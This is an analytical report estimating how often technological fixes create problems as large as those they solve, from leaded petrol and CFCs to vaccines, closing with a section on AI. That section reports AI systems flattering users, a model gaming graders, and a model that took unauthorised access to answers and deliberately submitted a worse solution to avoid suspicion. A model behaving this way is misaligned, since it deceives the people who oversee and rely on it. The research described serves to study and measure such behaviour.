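Burning fossil fuels emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each extra tonne does about $190 of damage over its lifetime, so one year's emissions do about $7 trillion of damage, equal to about 6 per cent of world output. Other estimates run from about $50 to over $1,000 a tonne, which would put the total between about $2 trillion and over $38 trillion. Air pollution from fossil fuels also kills people, with published estimates ranging from about 1 million to more than 8 million deaths a year.

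At $190 a tonne, fossil fuels would fall short of the lenient threshold only if they were worth more than $70 trillion a year, which is over 60 per cent of world output. Counting deaths from air pollution raises that figure further. A world that had never burned fossil fuels might well be that much poorer, but people would have used more wood, water and wind, and later more nuclear and solar power, so not all of the difference can be credited to fossil fuels.

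The conclusion about fossil fuels is less certain if we count deaths. Before industrialisation, about 30 in every 1,000 people died each year, compared with about 8 now. At the old rate, about 180 million more people would die each year in today's population. If climate change kills 250,000 people a year, as WHO projects for the coming decades, and air pollution kills 1 million, fossil fuels would miss the lenient threshold if they deserved at least 7 per cent of the credit for that improvement. If air pollution kills 8 million, they would have to deserve at least 46 per cent to miss it. Fossil fuels probably meet the lenient threshold overall, but less clearly than cars do.

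Whether fossil fuels meet the strict threshold depends on the alternative. Compared with the options available in 1900, they almost certainly did more good than harm. But new solar and wind farms now often produce electricity more cheaply than new coal plants, so a coal plant built today may bring little extra benefit and a lot of extra harm. Fossil fuels also keep doing harm long after people have used the energy, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

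### From counts to a rate

The obvious way to turn these verdicts into a rate is to divide the number of fixes that met a threshold by the number of fixes. With a small sample this can give silly answers. If a town has had only three restaurants and none of them closed, the obvious method puts the chance that the next one will close at zero. A common correction is:

estimated rate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

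Here n is the number of cases and k is the number that met the threshold. The formula adds one imaginary case that half met the threshold. For the three restaurants it gives 0.5 ÷ 4, or about 13 per cent. The correction hardly matters in a large sample. For example, 400 cases out of 2,000 give 20 per cent with or without it.

If 4 of 20 fixes met a threshold, the estimate would be 4.5 ÷ 21, or about 21 per cent. Twenty cases are too few to be precise, though. Even if they were a random sample, and even if every verdict were correct, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent. (This is a 95 per cent interval, calculated with the same assumptions as the formula.)

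None of the 16 fixes clearly meets the strict threshold, and three are disputed. Two clearly or probably meet the lenient threshold, and seven are disputed. The middle row of the table below counts each disputed fix as half a case.

| How disputed fixes count | Strict: cases of 16 | Strict: rate | Lenient: cases of 16 | Lenient: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None meets the threshold | 0 | 3% | 2 | 15% |
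| Each counts as half | 1.5 | 12% | 5.5 | 35% |
| All meet the threshold | 3 | 21% | 9 | 56% |

For the middle row, the 95 per cent intervals are 2 to 30 per cent at the strict threshold and 15 to 59 per cent at the lenient one. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 16 fixes are not a random sample and some of their harms share a cause. Cars, electricity and farm machinery all used fossil fuels, so a new discovery about air pollution could change several verdicts at once.

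### What moves the estimate

The choice of threshold affects the rate most, roughly tripling it. The next table starts from the middle estimates and makes one other change at a time.

| Change | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% | 35% |
| Leave out cars and fossil fuels | 7% | 27% |
| Use only the nine engineering entries | 20% | 50% |
| Use only the seven health entries | 6% | 19% |
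| Count seven vaccines separately | 9% | 26% |
| Judge the fixes by what people knew in 1970 | 9% | 26% |
| Suppose some apparently safe fixes turn out to be harmful | 18% | 47% |
| Suppose successes were twice as likely to be listed | 21% | 52% |

One could reasonably leave out cars and fossil fuels, because people adopted them more for convenience and profit than to reduce a specific harm. But a rule that excluded every profitable technology would remove some of the most damaging ones, which is an equally good reason to keep them.

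The two lists differ greatly in how often a fix created a problem as serious as the one it solved. Most of the health entries are medicines, vaccines or nutrients whose benefits are easy to measure in lives, while the engineering entries include machines and fuels that changed whole economies. The difference is probably real, but lists of nine and seven cases are too short to measure it.

The rates also depend on how the lists group fixes. The CDC counts vaccination as one entry, but credits it with eradicating smallpox and controlling polio, measles, rubella, tetanus, diphtheria and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of meningitis. Counting these seven vaccines separately would add six safe fixes and lower both rates. The NAE likewise put tractors, combine harvesters and cotton pickers into one entry.

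The 1970 row shows how the rate depends on when the fixes are judged. Scientists had not yet linked CFCs to ozone loss, few people worried about global warming, and the ageing of rich societies had barely begun. Someone judging the same fixes then would probably not have counted refrigeration or family planning at the lenient threshold, and would have classed fossil fuels as disputed. The lenient rate has since risen from 26 to 35 per cent, although no fixes were added to the list.

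Some harms are probably still undiscovered. Cancers caused by scans, for example, can take decades to appear. The table includes a guess that one more fix will turn out to meet the strict threshold and two more the lenient one. Wulf thought that surprises would become harder to avoid because engineers now build systems too complex for anyone to predict everything they will do. But people can reduce a harm once they find it, as they did with CFCs, and the benefits keep adding up in the meantime.

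The lists favour successes, which lowers the estimate. Nobody nominates leaded petrol as a great achievement, although it improved the efficiency of the car engines that the NAE honoured. The arithmetic used for remembered failures can be reversed to correct for this. At the lenient threshold, 35 per cent is equivalent to odds of 6 to 11. If a successful fix were twice as likely as a harmful one to be listed, the true odds would be 12 to 11, or 52 per cent. The actual ratio is unknown, and the lists also omit many modest successes, such as eyeglasses, which pushes the estimate up.

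The 12 fixes covered earlier provide a rough check because they are biased towards harmful fixes, while the two lists are biased against them. Two of the 12, CFCs and leaded petrol, probably meet the strict threshold, and deterrence and tube wells are uncertain. Counting each uncertain case as half gives three of 12. If harmful fixes were two to five times as likely to be included as other fixes, the true rates are 6 to 14 per cent at the strict threshold and 17 to 33 per cent at the lenient one. These ranges are somewhat lower than the estimates from the two lists but overlap with them.

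Weed control and medicines have even lower rates, of a few per cent, but each new product in those fields is tested, and few are on the scale of the car. For major fixes, a reasonable range is 5 to 25 per cent at the strict threshold and 20 to 55 per cent at the lenient one.

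## What distinguishes the fixes that created large problems, and were they foreseen?

Fixes were most likely to create a large problem when the harm took ten years or more to appear. This delay distinguishes the harmful fixes from the safe ones better than any other feature, though with only 12 cases the pattern could be due to chance. Scientists foresaw about half of the large problems, but governments typically took about 20 years to act on a warning.

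### Six features compared

The table lists the 12 fixes covered individually in earlier sections, in rough order of harm ratio. By-products "build up" if they stay in the environment for years. Harm appears "only at large scale" if one person's use does almost no damage. A "long delay" means at least ten years between wide use and clear evidence of harm. A problem is "hard to reverse" if it would last at least ten years after people stopped using the fix. "Partly" covers mixed cases and cases where it is too early to tell.

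| Fix | Harm ratio | Opponent adapts | By-products build up | Harm only at large scale | Long delay | Hard to reverse | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 8 or more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CFCs | Probably above 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear deterrence | 0.005 to 12 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tube wells in Bangladesh | 0.3 to 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
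| Low-sulphur ship fuel | 0.05 to 0.8 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Green Revolution | 0.05 to 0.4 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Antibiotics | 0 to 0.48 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| HFCs | 0 to 0.14 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| HFOs | Probably 0 to 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Oral polio vaccine | About 0.001 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
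| Oral rehydration therapy | Well below 0.1 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Smallpox vaccination | Well below 0.1 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first six fixes probably meet the lenient threshold. If each "partly" counts as half, a long delay best separates them from the other six (5 against 1.5), followed by harm only at large scale (4 against 2.5). The differences for reversibility (3.5 against 2.5) and by-products (3 against 2) are too small to mean much. An adapting opponent was slightly less common among the first six (1.5 against 2).

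Delay plausibly matters because if a product hurts people quickly, someone usually stops it before billions of people use it. The liquid sulfa preparation that killed about 100 Americans in 1937 left the market within weeks. CFCs caused no such quick harm, so nobody had a similar reason to stop selling them.

But luck could also explain the pattern. Not counting HFOs, whose by-product may prove harmless, six fixes had a long delay, and five of those were in the harmful group. If delays were scattered at random among the 12 fixes, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4 per cent of the time. But the table compares six features, and the chance that at least one of them would show such aрattern is about 22 per cent. Counting HFOs as a delayed harm raises these figures to 12 and 54 per cent. Knowing how each case turned out also makes it hard to fill in such a table fairly.

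Use almost everywhere was more common among the safe fixes (5.5) than among those that created large problems (3.5). This can happen because wide use increases the total harm, but raises the ratio of harm to benefit only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. Giving a vaccine to twice as many people, for example, roughly doubles both the deaths it prevents and the harm it does, so the ratio stays about the same.

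Leaded petrol and CFCs, the two worst cases, also solved fairly small problems that had other solutions. Refiners could have prevented knocking without lead for a few cents a litre, and manufacturers could have built refrigerators that leaked less. HFCs resemble CFCs on almost every feature, but they replaced something so damaging that their ratio of harm caused to harm prevented is low. A small benefit over the alternatives may be a better warning sign than any of the six features, although such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results.

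### Three rules for a fix that works

In December 2008 the policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for judging in advance whether a fix will work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives them roughly as follows:

1. The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
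2. People can judge the results by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination follows all three rules. A vaccine protects a child however skilled or attentive the nurse is, and Sarewitz and Nelson point out that it does so even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. Doctors can count measles cases, and researchers have been improving the same basic product for two centuries.

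Teaching children to read has none of these advantages. Success depends on the teacher, the child and the classroom, and no method has won lasting, widespread acceptance. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. For problems like this, they advise funding research as a long-term search for knowledge, with a significant chance of failure, instead of promising a solution soon.

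Oral rehydration therapy fits the rules well. The drink works no matter who mixes it, as long as the proportions are right. Doctors could see that fewer patients died, and WHO had a standard recipe to improve. But the charity BRAC had to train millions of households, and Sarewitz and Nelson expected fixes that rely on training to struggle.

The rules work less well for climate change. According to Hill, Sarewitz and Nelson's *Three rules for technological fixes* concluded that research should focus on air capture, the use of machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, rather than on low-carbon energy. Air capture did seem to fit the rules. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cancels a tonne emitted anywhere, engineers can measure the amount removed, and one design used a chemical process borrowed from paper mills.

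But the rules leave out cost. *Sucking carbon out of the air* (Jones, 2008) reported one engineer's guess that air capture would cost $100 to $200 a tonne "in an optimistic world". Fifteen years later, Romm (2023) reported that the co-chief executive of Climeworks, a leading air-capture company, said its prices could still be as high as $300 a tonne in 2050. At that price, capturing one year's emissions from fossil fuels would cost about $11 trillion, or nearly a tenth of world output. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) found that carbon removal still came mainly from planting trees. Meanwhile, solar and wind power, which Sarewitz and Nelson had ranked lower, became cheap enough to compete with new coal plants.

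Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard device to improve, and his first results were partly accidental. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to eliminate unpromising approaches, not to pick a winner.

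The rules also cover only the problem a fix is meant to solve, so a policymaker who relied on them in 1923 would have approved leaded petrol. It satisfied all three rules, because a little lead stopped knocking in ordinary engines, drivers could hear the difference, and the engine already existed.

### Problems of working badly and of working well

In The Technium's *Class 1 / Class 2 Problems*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly defines Class 1 problems as those that arise because a technology does not work perfectly, and Class 2 problems as those that arise because it works perfectly. Facial recognition that often fails on people with dark skin has a Class 1 problem. If it never failed, companies and governments could track anyone in public, which would be a Class 2 problem.

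Kelly thinks businesses will solve most Class 1 problems because customers want products that work. Early mobile phones were bulky, expensive and unreliable, and competition fixed most of that. Class 2 problems are harder because the product already does what its buyers want, so solving them takes laws, education or new social norms.

Five of the six fixes that probably meet the lenient threshold did most of their damage, or pose most of their danger, while working as intended. CFCs reached the stratosphere because they were as unreactive as Midgley wanted, and cleaner ship fuel warms the planet because it contains less sulphur. The safest fixes mostly had Class 1 problems, such as too much salt in a rehydration drink or a polio vaccine virus that regained its ability to paralyse. Redesigns led by public agencies, rather than the market, helped with both. Antibiotic resistance fits neither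 class neatly, since the drugs kill susceptible bacteria as intended but stop working as the resistant survivors spread.

The tube wells are an exception. A well that delivers poisonous water works badly, but families could not taste the arsenic, so they kept buying wells. Businesses have a reason to fix a Class 1 problem only if their customers notice it.

### From warning to response

People foresaw three of the six largest problems before the fix came into wide use or soon afterwards. Doctors warned about exhaust from leaded petrol the year after the petrol went on sale. In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of physicists in Chicago warned the American government that using the atomic bomb could start a nuclear arms race. Scientists had been studying the cooling effect of sulphur emissions from ships for two decades before the 2020 limit on them.

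The other three problems were closer to surprises. CFCs had been on sale for 44 years before anyone connected them with ozone, and Bangladesh had been installing wells for about two decades before its engineers found arsenic. Borlaug celebrated the tube wells that later drained Punjab's groundwater. The fixes whose problems people foresaw did not turn out clearly better than the others.

The delay between a warning and a serious response has two parts, and the slow part differs from case to case. The ozone hole was reported 11 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, but governments then needed only two years to agree on a treaty. Arsenic was discovered in Bangladesh ten years after the first diagnoses in West Bengal, and mass testing started about seven years later. Doctors recognised antibiotic resistance within about a decade of Fleming's warning, but a global plan took roughly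 60 years longer. Both parts were slow for leaded petrol. Rich countries began removing it about 50 years after the first warning, and the last country followed nearly 50 years later.

For the nine fixes whose problems have drawn a major response, the median time from warning to response is about 20 years, counting the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles as the first response to the nuclear danger. The true figure is higher because this median excludes problems that still have no comparable response, such as TFA and the warming from cleaner ship fuel.

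CFCs were unusually easy to deal with because only a few companies made them and substitutes were within reach. Reducing antibiotic use means changing the habits of millions of doctors, patients and farmers, the kind of persuasion Weinberg hoped technology would make unnecessary. But leaded petrol also had few producers and good substitutes, and action on it was still delayed. The European Environment Agency lists other causes of delay, including strong opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favour the status quo and the short term.

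### How many warnings are false alarms?

Acting faster on warnings would be a mistake if most of them were wrong. For the agency's first collection of cases, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For the second collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, think tanks, universities and campaign groups, and compiled the list of 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

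Four cases met the criteria. The United States vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators also delayed food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for about 20 years. In 1971 the government planted extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest.

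Of the other 84 cases, 28 were real risks and 32 were still unsettled. In 11, no government had regulated anything. In seven, critics had considered only some of the possible harms, and six involved trade-offs between risks.

The figure of 4.5 per cent (four out of 88) measures how often critics of regulation were right, not how often warnings are wrong, because most of the list came from a few works by such critics. One of them, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, is a source for 28 of the 88 cases. Other critics had dismissed acid rain, ozone loss, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, so the list includes many real risks. It may omit false alarms that everyone accepts as mistakes, because nobody still argues about them.

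Hansen and Tickner's judgements could also lower the count of false alarms. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that they classified some highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their conclusion that genuine false alarms are rare.

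The rate of false alarms depends heavily on which cases are included. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or false alarms, 12.5 per cent were false alarms. Adding the 11 alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, would raise the rate to 35 per cent if all 11 were false.

A study with a better sample had a similar result. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes Allan Mazur's book on 31 public health warnings from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had chosen the warnings by 1977, before much of the later evidence was available, so the list is less likely to favour one outcome. Mazur judged 18 warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken. Warnings were more often valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency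 or campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference.

Even with a false alarm rate of 42 per cent, acting on many warnings would be justified, because a precaution is often a much smaller burden than the harm it might prevent. But precautions can also do harm. By mid-December 1976, American health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so officials suspended the swine flu vaccination programme. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have avoided most of the harm, but the committee never really discussed it.

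### Do forecasters underestimate the response?

A warning can be right about a danger but wrong about how people will respond. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters too often assume that people will fail to act to prevent a disaster. He suggests that this is because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because people often confuse predicting what will happen with warning what will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction can also make itself false by prompting people to act, as may have happened with the Y2K bug, a date error that programmers rushed to fix before 2000.

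Of the 12 cases, CFCs best support Schubert's view, because governments banned these profitable and very useful chemicals before most of the predicted damage occurred. HFCs also support it, since the Kigali Amendment should prevent most of the warming they would otherwise cause. Leaded petrol, antibiotics and Punjab's groundwater count against it, because people knew about those problems for decades and did little.

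Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. He thinks this is more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to see, seems less urgent than other concerns, or is technically harder to prevent than first thought. Conflict and free-riding also make it more likely, and Punjab is a clear example of free-riding. A farmer there who pumps less water bears the whole loss, while the neighbours share the benefit.

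Even the supporting cases are weaker evidence than they look. Schubert's claim is about forecasts, so testing it requires predictions made in advance. The simulation in which two-thirds of the ozone layer disappears dates from 2009, long after the treaty, and described a world that governments had already avoided. The forecast of 10 million deaths a year from resistant infections by 2050 was made in advance, and the more recent estimate is 1.91 million, but the two used different methods, so the lower figure does not show that governments responded well. One reader of Schubert's essay suggested checking a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be a much better test than a list of famous examples.

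Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making more conditional predictions, which state what will happen if people act in a certain way. HFC projections already do this, giving one figure for warming without limits on HFCs and a much lower one if governments keep to the Kigali schedule.

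## Do these rates carry over to advanced AI?

The historical rates are a fair starting point for a single use of AI, such as a tool that searches software for security flaws, but a poor guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole, which has no close precedent. The fixes that developers have made to AI systems, or with them, brought new problems within a few years. So far these look smaller than the problems the fixes solved. One that could still grow is that some models learn to do whatever they predict will earn a high score.

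### What to compare AI with

An insurer estimating how long a marathon-running smoker will live could start from the death rate of smokers or that of marathon runners. The two rates are very different, and statistics alone cannot settle which to use. This is the reference class problem. The insurer can solve it by finding records of smokers who run marathons, but someone forecasting the effects of AGI has no records of earlier AGIs to use.

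If advanced AI is a technological fix like antibiotics or refrigeration, the estimate from the 16 listed fixes applies, giving a 5 to 25 per cent chance of meeting the strict threshold and a 20 to 55 per cent chance of meeting the lenient one. AI might instead resemble the shift to farming or industry, which reorganised whole societies. Only a handful of such revolutions have happened, and the best-known ones went badly for many of the people who lived through them.

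AI could also be more like the arrival of a new intelligent species, as humans were when they reached Australia and the Americas. Most large mammals there died out afterward, and many researchers think hunting was at least partly to blame. This precedent is alarming, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate, and the arrival of humans wasn't a technical fix.

### Technological revolutions and the people who lived through them

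The 2026 essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, on the forum LessWrong, argues for comparing AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It accepts that both made people better off in the long run, but argues that they harmed the vast majority of those immediately affected. Early farmers often ate worse, worked more and had more infectious disease than hunter-gatherers, and they were shorter. In the mid-nineteenth century, pollution, disease and factory accidents raised death rates in British industrial towns, especially among children.

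The essay adds three more transformations. Writing helped rulers tax and control people long before most people could read. Iron made better ploughs but also better weapons. Electricity, computing and telecommunications, which the essay treats as one transformation, brought surveillance and dependence on fragile networks.

Vaccines, sanitation and infection control are exceptions that helped people immediately and kept helping them. According to the essay, this is because they do good directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first. This fits the two lists of great achievements, where the health entries did better than the engineering ones.

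The author admits writing "the bottom line" before looking for evidence. Farming and industry inspired the thesis, so they cannot also be used to test it. To widen the sample, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest transformations and then for their near-term effects. ChatGPT listed only benefits, so the author asked instead whether there was a plausible case that each had been harmful at first, and concedes that this was a leading question. Almost any large change has a plausible case against it, so the selection bias here is unusually easy to see.

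One reader objected that industry did not create all the misery of industrial towns, since cities had been deadly since Roman times and child labour was normal before factories. The reader also thought electricity and telephones had helped their users quickly, with few side effects.

The rate depends heavily on how we handle these objections. The table applies the formula used for the 16 fixes to the number of revolutions that made most people living at the time worse off.

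| Which cases count as harmful | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five transformations | 5 of 5 | 92% |
| Only farming and industry | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| Only farming and industry, with the three health exceptions added to the list | 2 of 8 | 28% |
| None, because the long-run benefits outweigh the early harm | 0 of 5 | 8% |

The last row uses the same five cases as the first and changes only the time window. Someone deciding whether AI will be good for humanity over 1,000 years might use the 8 per cent figure, but it is little reassurance to someone who expects to live another 40 years.

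The author's forecast is more modest than the argument suggests. It applies only if superintelligent AI arrives and by 2040 transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, agree that the future is at least moderately good. In that case, the author gives odds of 2 to 1 that people will widely agree there was a period when AI clearly did more harm than good. The forecast would be correct even if AI did net harm for one year and then brought centuries of benefit, an outcome that would fall far short of both thresholds.

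### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They reject the comparison with a new species. They use "normal" to describe current AI, predict how it will develop and recommend how to treat it.

Much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on how slowly technologies spread. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as a language model, from building products on it, such as a code editor, and from the adoption and adaptation that follow. Each step takes time, and there is a "big gap between models and products". If that is right, people will have years to notice side effects before AI does most of the world's work.

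The LessWrong essay agrees that AI is like earlier technological revolutions and disputes only how well those went. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" without good reason. The objection is sound, because an unprecedented technology could also start slowly. But even if AI were unprecedented, slow adoption would still give people time to respond.

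These arguments are all about AI that does not exist yet. There are fewer examples of fixes made to or with today's AI systems, but they are a much closer comparison.

### Human feedback and flattery

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. From 2022, developers largely fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. In OpenAI's 2022 report on the method, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger. Models trained with the method also made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text (21 per cent against 41 per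 cent).

People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants all tended to flatter users by agreeing with them. Human judges and the models that predict human preferences both sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above an accurate one. Flattery is therefore a side effect of training assistants to give answers people prefer, even when that training works as designed.

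The best-known failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery.

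The rollback removed one bad version, but models still tended to flatter users. Later in 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Several families have also sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame partly on ChatGPT. But training on human feedback is what made the models useful to ordinary people, so it probably does more good than the flattery does harm. It is hard to say whether the harm is a tenth as large as the benefit, because no one has measured the two in comparable units.

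### Automatic grading and reward-seeking

Flattery can't change the result of an automatic test, because a program either passes or fails. Developers now train models on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems that software can grade, mainly to make the models more capable. This has worked very well, but a model can learn to get good grades without solving the problems.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. A model is reward-hacking if it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and reward-seeking if it works out what will score well and acts on that. A model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and its behaviour looks perfect as long as the grader is good.

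This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. The model is reward-seeking if the two copies behave differently, each favoring what it believes its grader rewards.

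They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, showed a similar upward trend on average.

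The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The o3 versions were also not the ones OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues cite related behaviour in other models, including one from Anthropic that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

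The usual fix for a bad shortcut is more varied training, which stops the shortcut from working. But variety may backfire by encouraging reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants helps on every kind of test. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They argue that developers need to identify these pressures to fix the root cause of bad behaviour.

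Other remedies only partly work. Developers can tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that doing so doesn't teach it to disobey, but this can still have unwanted effects later. OpenAI has trained models directly on traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the benefits on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

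The known damage from reward-seeking is small compared with the value of models that can program. The expected harm could be far larger, because a model that behaves well only to earn reward may behave badly when it isn't being graded. As with nuclear deterrence, the harm ratio depends almost entirely on the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

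Attackers break into computers through flaws in software, and AI has become very good at finding these flaws. On one academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

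By 2 November, the project had produced 37,966 findings, but repairs had not kept up. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, who are often unpaid. VulnCheck, the security firm whose analysis is behind that article, calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the project had added 11,813 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

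These numbers make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including cases where they never replied to the report. That would be about 12 per cent of the flaws reported, instead of 4 per cent. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

But many of the reports are wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports. Of those, 19 described no real security flaw, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting a decision. Anthropic had people check only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them.

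When AI finds software flaws, the new danger is that attackers learn about flaws they would otherwise have missed. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and anyone who has not installed the repair is still exposed. An unrepaired flaw is not new harm, because it was in the software before AI found it.

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of security flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). With that share steady, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400.

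Other counts show smaller increases. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent in a year, while published flaws rose by 105 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Google's researchers attribute most of that rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, possibly with AI's help (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

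Attackers would have used AI even if defenders had not, so little of this increase is due to Glasswing. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. If attackers would otherwise have exploited 1.4 per cent of the 629 repaired flaws, the repairs kept about nine from being exploited. The harm ratio is then about 0.2 if attackers would never have found those two flaws on their own, and zero if they would have. Two cases are far too few for a reliable ratio, and this one does not count the maintainers' wasted time.

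In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well two AI models could repair six serious and complicated software flaws. Both models had a low success rate. Their repairs often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. These results are weak evidence about routine flaws, and newer models may do better, but for now people still have to do the slow work of checking repairs.

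The backlog may also shrink by itself. According to Hinton, researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

### How large and how fast?

None of these three problems clearly meets either threshold, but the verdicts are less secure than those for most of the older fixes.

| Fix and new problem | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Response |
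|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: flattery | Probably not met | Disputed | Bad update withdrawn from the third day, general problem unsolved after at least three years |
| Automatic grading: reward-seeking | Disputed: depends on the risk of disaster | Disputed | Partial remedies within a year of measurement |
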